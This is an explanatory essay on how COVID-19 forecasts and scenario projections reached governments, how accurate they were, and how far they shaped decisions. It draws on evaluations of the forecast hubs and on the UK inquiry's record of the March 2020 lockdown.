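# Did crowd and model forecasts change government decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic?

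## What forecasts did governments receive, and when can a forecast change a decision?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments regularly received estimates of infections, hospital admissions and deaths. Epidemiologists produced most of them, using mathematical models of how the virus spread. Statisticians, technology companies and members of the public contributed others. Officials had these estimates when they decided whether to close schools, open emergency hospitals, vaccinate children or lift restrictions. It is hard to establish how much the estimates changed those decisions, partly because most accounts of their influence come from the people who produced the estimates.

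### What the numbers meant

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, with probabilities attached. COVID-19 forecasts usually looked one to four weeks ahead. The US federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), published a typical one on 20 January 2021 in its bulletin *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021). The agency combined the work of 37 modelling groups into a single forecast, called an ensemble, and predicted between 17,000 and 29,300 new deaths in the week ending 13 February. Such a range is called a prediction interval, and the outcome should fall inside it with a stated probability.

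A nowcast is an estimate of the present, which officials need because their data arrive late, and it can be as wrong as a forecast. In December 2021 American laboratories took about two weeks to sequence a virus sample, so the CDC used a statistical model to estimate the new Omicron variant's share of current cases. The agency first estimated the share for 18 December at 73% of new cases, then cut it to 23%, as WHYY reported in *The CDC slashes estimates of omicron’s prevalence in the U.S.*

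A scenario projection is an estimate of what would happen if certain conditions held. In one round of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, for example, teams examined how extending the vaccination programme to children would affect the epidemic. Modellers do not usually say how likely a scenario's conditions are. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, therefore call scenario projections conditional predictions and forecasts unconditional ones. Forecasters make assumptions too. Seven of the groups in the January 2021 ensemble assumed that social distancing would change, and the rest assumed that it would stay the same. According to Runge and colleagues, a forecaster tries to include the uncertainty about such assumptions in a single forecast, while a scenario modeller deliberately varies some of them.

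A reasonable worst case is a severe but plausible scenario that British government departments plan for. SPI-M-O, the government's modelling committee, described one in *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario*, dated 30 July 2020, in which 85,000 people would die between July 2020 and March 2021. The committee assumed that infections would double by the end of August and again in early September, hold level through October, and quadruple in November before new measures cut contacts outside the household to half their normal level. It gave no probability for this sequence and wrote that it was "a scenario, not a prediction". When the document leaked that August, BBC News explained in *Coronavirus* that it was meant to help the health service and local authorities plan for the winter, including mortuaries and burials.

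Official bodies defined their terms differently. SPI-M-O's "medium-term projections" extended current trends for up to six weeks on the assumption that neither policy nor behaviour changed, so they were conditional even though they looked like forecasts. The Virginia Department of Health's *Modeling and Foresight during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) defines a "projection" as any past trend carried forward, and says a "forecast" may express its uncertainty through alternate scenarios. The distinction between forecasts and scenario projections matters most when someone later asks whether the modellers were right. Anyone can check a forecast or a nowcast against later data, but a scenario projection is much harder to check because its conditions almost never come about exactly.

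### Four supply routes

Britain relied on SPI-M-O, a government committee of mostly university modellers who ran their own models, compared the results and agreed a consensus. They passed it to SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advised ministers. Civil servants sat in as observers. According to *Chapter 5* (2023), the modelling chapter of a technical report on the pandemic in the UK, the committee wanted to base any estimate on at least three models, and disagreement between models was a useful sign of uncertainty. Early on, policymakers tended to ask the group to predict the future, but their requests improved as they learned what models could do.

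In the United States, any team could submit forecasts in a standard format to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which started in April 2020. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to FluSight, an influenza forecasting challenge that the CDC began in 2013. By January 2021, the Hub's contributors included Los Alamos National Laboratory, Microsoft and individuals who submitted models under their own names. A sister project, the Scenario Modeling Hub, started in December 2020 and worked with public health agencies to choose its questions.

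Australia's government hired a consortium to forecast the epidemic. Three research teams, later four, each simulated thousands of possible courses of the epidemic over the next 28 days for every state and territory. Each week they reviewed one another's results, dropped those they did not trust, and combined the rest into an ensemble that weighted the remaining teams equally. The combined forecast went into a weekly situation report for the main government advisory committees. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), who were members of the consortium, describe the arrangement in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*.

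Crowd platforms collect probabilities from many people and combine them. The best-known case in public health is Metaculus, a forecasting website. It and the Virginia Department of Health launched a tournament called Keep Virginia Safe in April 2021. Participants answered questions about the epidemic, as well as about behaviour and the economy, which epidemic models handle poorly.

### The decisions, and how far ahead each one looks

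The most drastic decisions were whether to close schools and businesses or order people to stay at home. Decisions about hospital capacity were more concrete. According to the CDC's *Behind the Model*, admissions forecasts helped hospitals plan surge staffing, the timing of elective procedures and the purchase of supplies. Governments also had to decide which age groups to vaccinate, when to offer boosters and when to reopen. They also issued public warnings, in which a published number might persuade people to stay at home without an order.

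These decisions need estimates over different periods. SPI-M-O explained in *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) that past infections determine much of what happens over the next three weeks. A lockdown announced today can do little to reduce next week's admissions, but extra nurses can do a good deal to help hospitals care for those patients. A two-week forecast is therefore more useful to a hospital manager than to a minister considering a lockdown, although it may show the minister how soon the wards will fill. The effects of a new restriction appear later. SPI-M-O warned that models become "quantitatively very uncertain" beyond six weeks. Vaccination campaigns run for months, and only scenario projections cover periods that long. Those of the Scenario Modeling Hub covered 3 to 24 months.

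### The cost-loss rule

Even a timely and accurate forecast can leave a decision exactly where it was. Weather forecasters have a simple way of showing why. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and that, without it, a bad event would cause a loss *L*. The event has probability *p*. Someone who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. Someone who does not will pay, on average, *p* × *L*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

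*p* > *C* / *L*

Palmer and Richardson write in *Decisions, decisions…!* that if a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the user should take it whenever the forecast probability of that loss exceeds 0.1.

In an invented example, a hospital surge ward costs 2 million to open and prevents a loss of 10 million if a surge comes. The threshold is 2/10, or 20%.

| Forecast probability of a surge | Average loss without the ward | Cost of the ward | Cheaper choice |
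|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.5 million | 2 million | Open it |
| 25% | 2.5 million | 2 million | Open it |
| 15% | 1.5 million | 2 million | Leave it closed |

If the forecast falls from 35% to 25%, the manager has learned something but should still open the ward, because the choice changes only if the forecast falls below 20%.

The same arithmetic shows how much a forecast is worth. Suppose the manager initially puts the chance of a surge at 25%, and a new forecast is equally likely to put it at 15% or 35%. Without the forecast, the manager opens the ward and pays 2 million. With it, the manager keeps the ward closed if the forecast is 15%, saving half a million on average, and opens it if the forecast is 35%, saving nothing. The forecast is therefore worth 250,000 before anyone has seen it. If the two possible forecasts were 22% and 28%, the manager would open the ward either way, so the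 forecast would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

The rule is harder to apply to a lockdown. Few people agree on how to value the harm from closing schools or the deaths avoided, and epidemic models do not supply either value. *Chapter 5* states explicitly that this kind of modelling cannot weigh the burden of disease against economic and social harm. Two ministers can accept the same forecast and still reasonably disagree about a lockdown because they have different thresholds for acting.

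The rule also requires the probability of a particular event, and officials often received something else, such as a range for next month's deaths rather than the chance that hospitals would run out of beds. Moss and colleagues could calculate the relevant probability when the state of Victoria made reopening depend on average case numbers. They counted the share of simulated epidemics that met each target by each date. A reasonable worst case comes with no probability. It is still a sensible basis for cheap preparations, since a precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 1%, but it is a poor basis for expensive ones.

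Roulston and Smith point out in *The boy who cried wolf* that the cost-loss rule prescribes how people should respond to a warning, whereas the value of a real warning depends on how they do respond. A forecast may therefore pass the rule's threshold without a government acting on it.

### Delivered, considered, decisive

Influence comes in degrees, and each degree calls for its own evidence.

A forecast was *delivered* if officials received it. A distribution list, a covering email or a dated report is enough to show this. Between February and May 2020, for instance, researchers surveyed experts in infectious disease modelling about the course of the American epidemic and sent the combined answers directly to state and federal health agencies (*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*). This shows that the agencies were sent the forecasts, but not whether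 the forecasts affected any decision. Officials can receive forecasts for months without anyone knowing whether they help. In July 2020, SAGE asked several recipients of SPI-M's short-term forecasts, including the medical director of the National Health Service, to confirm that the forecasts were useful and to suggest improvements (*SAGE 47 minutes*, 2020).

A forecast was *considered* if records such as minutes, briefing slides or sworn testimony show officials discussing or citing it. One exhibit from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) is a set of slides that compares the government's worst case with current numbers and with a second scenario. Slides like these, together with evidence of who saw them and what was said, would show that officials discussed a projection.

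A forecast was *decisive* if officials would probably have chosen differently without it. Good evidence would be a dated plan to do one thing, then the forecast, then a dated decision to do another, with the forecast among the reasons given at the time. A trigger, meaning a threshold set in advance for starting or ending a measure, is better evidence because officials commit to it before they see the numbers. A later statement that the forecast mattered is weaker evidence. Virginia's health department wrote in 2022 that modelling had been "instrumental" in the state's decision to pause work on field hospitals. The department was claiming decisive influence, but it had coordinated the modelling itself and was writing two years after the decision.

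Much of the published literature uses verbs that fit either of the two higher levels. Moss and colleagues write that their reports "directly informed" many Australian policy decisions, but that they lacked the capacity to formally assess how readers interpreted the 152 reports. Kerr and colleagues write that American scenario projections "helped support" the decision to vaccinate children aged 5 to 11. Both statements may well be true, but we can't infer from them what officials would have done without the reports or projections.

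### Why decisive influence is hard to show

Historians can only guess what governments would have decided in March 2020 without the models, and the guess is difficult because forecasts were never the only information governments had. A minister who read that hospitals would soon be full could also see them filling and neighbouring countries closing their schools. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* (Nunes, Thommes and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2023 workshop where modellers who had advised governments acknowledged that personal judgement and politics shaped decisions alongside the data.

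Short-term forecasts mostly extend the trends in the latest figures, so when a minister acts, either the forecast or the raw data could have prompted the decision. A forecast that contradicts the current trend makes it easier to tell which one did. The Australian consortium produced one in June 2022, when it used genetic data on a new variant to predict a rise while reported cases were still falling.

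A warning that people heed can also make itself look wrong. If modellers project a disaster, the government acts and the disaster does not come, the projection looks like a blunder. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues discuss this in *Three ways in which pandemic models may perform a pandemic*, taking as their example the model that Imperial College London published in March 2020. They argue that a model may influence scientific advice, government policy and the behaviour of individuals, and that each effect can spoil its predictions. In their view, changing the course of an epidemic may even count as a way for a model to succeed. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski compares the situation to poker: a player who folds after learning that the odds are bad does not complain that the analysis was wrong because the money is still there, as he puts it in *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*

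The philosopher Eric Winsberg grants that this defence is true but calls it "extremely convenient", and a modeller whose numbers were too high can indeed always say that people listened. We can tell the cases apart by checking the stated assumptions. If a team projected deaths under existing policy, and far fewer people died even though policy stayed the same and people behaved much as before, the team was wrong. If the government brought in measures that the team had left out of its projection, the gap between projection and outcome doesn't show that the team was wrong or that it influenced the government, which may have acted for other reasons. Forecasts of hospital admissions a week or two ahead are least affected by this problem, because most of those patients have already caught the virus when the forecast is made.

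## Were the model forecasts accurate enough to act on?

Researchers know far more about the accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts than about their influence. The people who ran the modelling hubs wrote most of the accuracy evaluations, often with the forecasting teams as co-authors. They were assessing their own work, but the teams had put their forecasts in public, dated archives before anyone knew the outcomes, which makes it hard to present the forecasts as more accurate than they were.

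### How a hub builds an ensemble

Every Monday the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from its teams. Each team sent its forecast as a list of quantiles. If a team's 90% quantile for deaths in Ohio the next week was 400, the team saw a 90% chance of 400 deaths or fewer. The hub asked for 23 quantiles for deaths, from 1% to 99%, for each of the next four weeks. The 50% quantile is the median forecast, and the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of the 95% prediction interval.

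The hub then checked that each set of quantiles was complete for all four weeks, had no negative values and was in ascending order (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*). A forecast could pass these checks and still be absurd. In February 2021, a backlog of old deaths appeared as a sudden spike in Ohio's figures, and the forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude.

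Finally the hub combined the forecasts one quantile at a time. It took every team's 2.5% quantile and averaged them, then did the same for the 5% quantile, and so on up the list. The kind of average matters a great deal. In this invented example, Team E has made a programming error:

| | 2.5% quantile | Median forecast | 97.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80 | 100 | 130 |
| Team B | 90 | 120 | 160 |
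| Team C | 70 | 110 | 150 |
| Team D | 100 | 130 | 180 |
| Team E | 900 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Ensemble using the mean | 248 | 292 | 364 |
| Ensemble using the median | 90 | 120 | 160 |

The US hub first combined its models' forecasts using the mean, then switched to the median in July 2020. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub made the same switch a year later, after a few anomalous forecasts had made its prediction intervals extremely wide. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compares the European ensembles recalculated both ways. For deaths one week ahead, the mean ensemble had 81% more error than a forecast of no change, and the median ensemble had 39% less.

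Combining forecasts helps because teams make different mistakes. One team may assume that people will become more cautious, while another carries the current trend forward. If the first forecast is too low and the second too high, the errors partly cancel. Officials also don't have to guess which team to trust each week. But combining can't remove an error that all the teams share, and averaging the teams' quantiles doesn't widen the range when they disagree. If one team predicts 90 to 110 deaths and another predicts 190 to 210, the averaged range is 140 to 160, which both teams consider very unlikely.

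### Coverage and the weighted interval score

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If a team issues 20 forecasts with 95% intervals, about 19 of the outcomes should fall inside. If only 12 do, coverage is 60% and the team was overconfident. But a team can easily get 100% coverage by making its intervals uselessly wide, such as zero to a million deaths every week.

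The weighted interval score, or WIS, therefore penalises width as well as misses. Each interval first gets a score of its own:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the interval

Here α is the probability left outside the interval, which is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. Suppose a team's median forecast is 50 deaths, its 50% interval is 40 to 60 and its 95% interval is 20 to 90, and 30 people die. The 50% interval scores 20 for its width plus 4 × 10 for the miss, or 60. The 95% interval contains the outcome, so it scores only its width, 70. A miss would have added 40 points for each death outside the interval, because outcomes should rarely fall outside a 95% interval.

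To get the WIS, one multiplies each interval score by its α, adds the error of the median forecast, and divides by the number of quantiles, here five:

WIS = (20 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.05 × 70) / 5 = 10.7

Lower scores are better. If 50 people had died, the same forecast would have scored 2.7. A team that had forecast only the number 50 would have scored 20 when 30 people died, because the WIS of a single number is its absolute error. A team gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes.

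Evaluators usually divide a model's WIS by that of a naive baseline, which predicts that the coming weeks will look like the last one and bases its uncertainty range on past weekly changes. A relative WIS of 0.61 means the model's error was 39% lower than the baseline's.

### Deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Four large evaluations used these measures, all on forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models of US deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021*, scored about 9.7 million case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021, 9.4 million of them for individual counties. Sherratt and colleagues covered cases and deaths in 32 countries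 over the year to March 2022. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, covered two periods between October 2020 and April 2021. This team had publicly registered its methods at the outset, so it could not choose a more favourable measure after seeing the results.

| Evaluation | What the ensemble forecast | Error compared with the baseline | Coverage of 95% intervals |
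|---|---|---|---|
| Cramer and colleagues | Deaths, US states | 39% less | 90% |
| Sherratt and colleagues | Deaths, Europe | 31% less at one week, 24% less at four | Close to 95% throughout |
| Bracher and colleagues | Deaths, Germany and Poland | Clearly less | Close to 95%, even at four weeks |
| Sherratt and colleagues | Cases, Europe | 38% less at one week, 10% less at four | About 95% at one week, then falling |
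| Bracher and colleagues | Cases, Germany and Poland | No better at three and four weeks | At four weeks, 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland |
| Lopez and colleagues | Cases, United States | Less for counties, states and the nation | Below 50% as the big waves grew |

The ensembles forecast deaths well enough that a hospital or mortuary service could reasonably have used them to plan for the next month, although in the United States the error was about 76% larger at four weeks ahead than at one. For cases more than two weeks ahead, German and Polish officials had little reason to prefer the ensemble to assuming that cases would stay at last week's number.

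Single models were a much riskier choice than ensembles. In the American study of deaths, nine models did no better than the baseline. In Europe the typical model had a relative WIS of 1.04, slightly worse than assuming no change. Lopez and colleagues found that only seven teams beat the baseline on cases at state level, and that no team's 50% intervals contained the outcome more than 36% of the time. The US death ensemble beat the baseline in every state. It produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, which is more useful to someone who has to choose a forecast in advance.

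Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because many of the people who will die in the next two or three weeks have already tested positive. Cases have no comparable early indicator. Researchers tried using internet searches, medical claims and online surveys to predict them, with modest gains. Sherratt and colleagues add that one infection usually leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast for more than two weeks ahead holds only if transmission and testing don't change. Death counts also change more smoothly than case counts, and health authorities correct them less often.

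Deaths are predictable because they follow infections that have already happened, but this also makes death forecasts less useful for controlling an epidemic. A reliable case forecast would have given ministers more time, but the modellers could not produce one.

Even the ensembles' advantage depends partly on the choice of baseline. Bracher and colleagues also tested a second simple rule, which assumes that if cases have risen or fallen steadily for three weeks, they will keep changing at the latest weekly rate. In early 2021, for German cases two weeks ahead, the ensemble had 27% less error than the no-change baseline but only 13% less than this rule.

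### Turning points and new variants

A score averaged over a year includes many weeks when the epidemic's trend did not change. The forecasts were much worse when it changed direction. In November 2020, as the American winter wave began, fewer than half of reported case counts fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals, even one week ahead. Coverage fell sharply again in the Delta wave of summer 2021. The CDC posted its last set of case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. In most places, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

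Death forecasts had a milder form of the same problem. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained 95% or more, but only because they were very wide.

Officials most need a forecast just before a wave begins, when they have to decide whether to change policy and recent case counts are least informative. They don't need a model to keep the current policy when cases have been falling for a month and are about to fall for another week.

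Lopez and colleagues note in the forecasts' defence that the ensemble often correctly predicted whether numbers would rise or fall and got only the speed wrong. But under the cost-loss rule, a hospital manager decides whether to prepare based on the probability of a surge, which overconfident forecasts get wrong. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of an outcome above its upper end. During the growth phases, more than half of the outcomes fell outside the interval, and since the forecasts underestimated growth, most of those must have been above it. A manager who would open a ward at a 20% risk could have read a risk of 2% or 3% and kept it closed.

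Forecasting teams missed the resurgence in Germany that came with the Alpha variant, although newspapers were writing about the possibility by early February 2021 because Alpha had already spread in Britain. German laboratories had sequenced few representative samples, and most of the models could not represent two variants at once. Cases began to rise again in late February. Only two of the teams forecasting for Germany built the variant into their models, both from 1 March, and one of them went straight from the most optimistic forecast in the group to the most pessimistic.

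Some teams did predict turning points. Two Polish groups with detailed simulations of their own country correctly predicted that cases would peak around the start of April 2021, while the ensemble predicted a continued rise. The groups were right partly because they had expected the government to tighten restrictions in late March, and it did. This makes their forecasts somewhat less useful to a government deciding whether to tighten restrictions, because the forecasts already assume what it will decide.

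Ray and colleagues tested weighting teams in the ensemble by their record over the previous 12 weeks. This helped with deaths, where a few teams were consistently good, but backfired with cases. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one in the US hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. Its weight in the ensemble rose just as the wave was starting to wane, and it kept predicting growth. Within weeks it went from the best score in the hub to the worst. Something similar happened with a different model during the Omicron wave.

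Judging forecasters only on turning points is also misleading, because a team that predicts a turn every week will be right whenever one comes. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. On 15 February 2021, one German model became the first to anticipate the Alpha rise, but it had wrongly predicted upturns earlier in the same decline. An official watching it at the time could not have known that this prediction, unlike the earlier ones, was correct.

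### Scoring forecasts by the decisions they support

A forecast can also score well on average and still not help with a particular decision. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a version of the cost-loss rule. Suppose a hospital pays *C* for each unit of a supply and loses *L* for each unit it turns out to lack. It should buy up to the 1 − *C*/*L* quantile of the forecast. If a unit costs a fifth of the loss it prevents, that is the 80% quantile, and the hospital has no direct use for the other 22 quantiles. The WIS averages over all 23, so in effect it scores the forecast for buyers with a wide range of cost-to-loss ratios. Its designers chose the usual equal weights because the result approximates an established statistical score, not to suit a particular public health decision.

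Marshall and colleagues proposed one remedy in 2023, the Weighted Contextual Interval Score, which adds a threshold for how much error the intended use can tolerate. Gerding and colleagues object that Marshall's group did not derive it from an explicit decision. They base their own measure, the allocation score, on the decision of an official who has a fixed supply to divide among several places and wants to leave as little need unmet as possible. Given a forecast, the best division makes the chance of running short the same everywhere. The score is the unmet need that results, minus what perfect foresight could not have avoided.

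In their example, a forecast puts the average need at 1 unit in one town and 4 in another, and an official has 10 units to divide. The best division under that forecast is 2 and 8. The towns turn out to need 1 and 10, so the second is 2 units short. With perfect foresight, the official would have sent 1 and 9 and still been 1 short, so the allocation score is 2 − 1 = 1. A forecast of 2 and 8 units would have earned the same score, because only the ratio between the towns matters for this decision.

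Gerding and colleagues then applied the allocation score to real forecasts of hospital admissions two weeks ahead during the Omicron wave, with an imaginary national supply of 15,000 units. For 3 January 2022, near the peak, the model with the second-best weighted interval score (WIS) of ten had the third-worst allocation score. Allocating by its forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. The model with the best allocation score predicted too few admissions overall but got the proportions between states about right.

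They also compared the forecasts with simply dividing the supply by population, which needs no forecast. Over 13 weeks, the hub's main ensemble left an average of 389 units of avoidable need unmet, against 464 for the population rule. No individual model beat the population rule. The ensemble's advantage was only 75 units out of 15,000, and in the peak week it did slightly worse than the rule, with 873 against 865. The exercise was hypothetical and left out fairness and any decision that would alter the epidemic itself, so its results don't apply to lockdowns. They still matter because sharing out scarce supplies is one of the uses forecasters most often cite to justify their work.

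### How forecasts have performed since

American hubs now focus on hospital admissions, which are more relevant to hospitals' decisions. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* gives average scores for real-time forecasts.

 In that 2025 paper the ensemble had 41% less error than a naive forecast for COVID-19 admissions, and 12% less for influenza.

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, most of them at the CDC or the university group behind the US hub, examined three influenza seasons. Their forecasts covered national admissions in the current week and the three weeks after it:

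| Season | Ensemble's error compared with the baseline | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 30% less | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 26% less | 91% |
| 2024–25 | 44% less | 92% |

In every season, some method of weighting teams by their recent accuracy would have beaten the plain median of their forecasts, but no single method did so consistently, so the CDC still uses the plain median. The prediction intervals contained the observed value least often in 2022–23, when influenza spread unusually early.

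Combining forecasts does not always make them more accurate. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that the national ensemble for COVID-19 admissions scored slightly worse than its component models did on average. For influenza, the ensemble had less than half the average error of its component models. The ensemble's 90% intervals contained close to 90% of the outcomes for every disease, over horizons of up to two weeks. Influenza admissions were hardest to predict around the peak in late December, when the forecast ranges were also wide.

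## Did model projections bring about the first lockdowns?

When governments closed schools and told people to stay at home in March 2020, ministers had scenario projections that modellers had built largely on early data from China. None of the COVID-19 forecasting hubs existed yet. In Britain, a public inquiry has since published emails, minutes and sworn testimony, so we can follow the decision almost day by day. The American record consists mostly of press briefings and advisers' later accounts.

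### How a model result reached British ministers

In *A consensus of evidence*, Graham Medley, the chair of SPI-M-O, says the committee worked on questions from officials and on issues its own members raised. Before agreeing a consensus, the modelling groups challenged one another's assumptions. Members asked "Tell me why I'm wrong" so often that they shortened it to TMWIW. They supplied the content of the consensus statement, but civil servants wrote most of it, for other civil servants to read. Research that a member published separately counted as the committee's view only if the statement included it.

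SAGE combined the modelling with evidence from virology, medicine and behavioural science. Its chairs were Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. SAGE normally reported to COBR, the government's emergency committee. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett (2025), records in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that this route broke down in the spring of 2020, and that advisers presented the science directly at meetings in 10 Downing Street between March and May. People from the prime minister's office also attended SAGE, including Ben Warner, a data specialist.

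On 11 February, Imperial College London published its first estimate of the share of infected people who would die. SPI-M-O wanted comparable figures from several groups, so it did not include such an estimate in a consensus statement until after 1 March. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Neil Ferguson, who led Imperial's COVID-19 team, complained about this delay. Medley concedes that reaching a consensus sometimes felt slow but thinks the result was worth it.

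The committee's work also depended on what officials asked. According to evidence from Steven Riley, another Imperial modeller, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023), officials asked SPI-M-O in February 2020 about school closures, delaying the peak and reasonable worst cases. They did not ask which scenario was most plausible, or whether restrictions could keep the epidemic from growing at all, although the government eventually adopted that policy.

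### The projections supported a different plan until mid-March

SAGE's reasonable worst case was adapted from one for pandemic influenza. In *Science and policy in extremis* (2021), the philosopher Jonathan Birch reconstructs the scenario from the published papers. In it, 80% of the population would catch the virus over about nine weeks and 1% of those infected would die, which meant roughly 520,000 deaths within three months. On 26 February, SAGE's draft advice already warned that demand for hospital beds would probably exceed supply well before the peak.

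Ferguson told the Inquiry that he considered these numbers the most likely outcome if the government did nothing more, and that calling them a worst case made them sound improbable. The difference matters under the cost-loss rule, because a likely disaster justifies a much more expensive precaution than an improbable one.

The scientists did not at first conclude from these numbers that Britain needed a lockdown. On 5 March, SAGE supported isolating people with symptoms and their households, then shielding elderly and vulnerable people about two weeks later. The aim was to lower the epidemic's peak and spread patients over a longer period. On 10 March, SAGE discussed a paper that favoured this limited set of measures over a stricter one. The reasoning was that if restrictions stopped almost all transmission in spring, most people would still lack immunity when the government lifted them,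 and a huge wave would follow in autumn.

Riley disagreed. On 1 March he drafted a paper comparing a rapid wave, which could kill 464,000 people, with immediate and successful suppression, which could limit deaths to 148. Suppression means keeping the average number of people each infected person infects below one, so that the epidemic shrinks. Riley knew the comparison looked strange, but China had just announced that it would keep the virus contained while restarting its economy, and he thought Britain had to consider the possibility. Ferguson replied that "everyone in policy circles" knew suppression could work, but that there was no appetite for the necessary measures.

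On 9 March, after hearing on the radio that ministers would discuss social distancing, Riley emailed SPI-M-O's secretariat and Medley. He recommended closing schools, having people work from home and adding any other possible distancing measure for three weeks. The next morning he sent the whole committee a revised paper with two objections to the government's plan. Intensive care would fill quickly, and people who saw this would change their behaviour without being told to. That would slow the epidemic, but immunity would build up far too slowly to end it, leaving hospitals overwhelmed for a long time. Riley added that the experience of other countries was enough to reach his conclusion without a model.

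Ferguson answered within an hour that the committee should assess policies rather than advocate one. His email of 11 March is the most useful document on what projections could do at that point. He wrote that the government already knew the projected infections, hospital demand and deaths, and believed it could cope, though with difficulty. "Policy will not change unless we can demonstrate convincingly" that the strategy would fail, or offer a concrete alternative. He also passed on Treasury advice that six months of intense distancing would cause a deep recession. Riley repeatedly asked for the economic analysis, including what an uncontrolled epidemic would cost, and never found it.

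If Ferguson was right about what ministers knew, they had received and considered projections of mass death but kept to their plan rather than ordering a lockdown.

### From 13 to 23 March

By Friday 13 March, the estimate of how many people had the virus had risen. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* puts the true number of cases at several times the previous estimate. SAGE's minutes for that day attribute the underestimate partly to a lag of five to seven days in the data that modellers were receiving. Britain was also testing few people outside hospitals, so nobody had been able to track the epidemic's growth. Birch cites later modelling that estimates total infections in England at 20,000 to 28,000 by 2 March and about two million by 23 March.

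The other change was that a few advisers inside 10 Downing Street began to say openly that the plan would fail. At a meeting on 13 March, David Halpern, who ran the government's Behavioural Insights Team, wrote "We are not ready" on a sheet of paper. Warner replaced the last two words with an obscenity. Halpern told the Inquiry that this was when the "penny dropped", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023). That weekend, officials worked through the options on a whiteboard, and Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, later gave the Inquiry a picture of it.

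Riley thought he could see his own work on the whiteboard. It included the point that the death rate would rise once hospitals were full, which few models included at the time, and its curves were shaped like an epidemic plotted on a logarithmic scale, as in his paper. Warner had attended the SAGE meeting that discussed the paper on 10 March. But Riley was careful not to claim too much, pointing out that many people inside and outside government were making similar arguments that week.

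On Monday 16 March, Imperial published Report 9, with Ferguson as lead author and Riley as a co-author. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor the public did anything. Under the best version of the existing British plan, about 250,000 people would still die in Great Britain even if every patient could be treated, and demand for intensive care would be at least eight times supply. The report concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

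The same day, SPI-M-O agreed that the government should add general social distancing and school closures as soon as practical, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and work from home. On 18 March, SAGE recommended closing schools, and they closed two days later. On 23 March, SAGE noted that London could run out of hospital capacity within ten days on its current course. That evening, Johnson ordered people to stay at home.

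### What Report 9 added

Ferguson's team wrote in the report that they had reached their conclusion "in the last few days", after refining their estimates of intensive care demand. Riley told the Inquiry that he did not accept this account. He had been making the same argument about hospitals for two weeks, and the Inquiry had heard from other modellers who had foreseen the problem in January or February.

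Birch also doubts that the bed numbers explain the change, because SAGE had known since February that beds would run out. He grants that Report 9 made the shortage vivid by plotting demand and capacity on one graph, four days after Vallance had shown the public a far more reassuring slide. But Birch thinks the report mattered because it described an alternative policy, in which schools would close whenever cases rose sharply and reopen when they fell, staying closed about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. Before Report 9, SAGE's papers had treated restrictions as a single episode lasting a few months.

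Birch wrote in 2021, before Riley's emails became public, and the emails slightly complicate his account. SPI-M-O and SAGE had Riley's case for suppression six days before Report 9. But Riley had proposed only a fixed period of restrictions, after which the country would reconsider its policy, and Ferguson had objected that nobody had explained how it would work. Report 9 answered that objection. It was also far more prominent than Riley's paper, and one of its authors was Ferguson, who had been defending the old plan.

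Report 9 is hard to credit with starting the change, because No 10 was already reconsidering its policy on 13 March, before the report was published. But the results had circulated among modellers beforehand, and advisers may have passed them on. The report probably gave the new policy scientific authority when ministers needed it.

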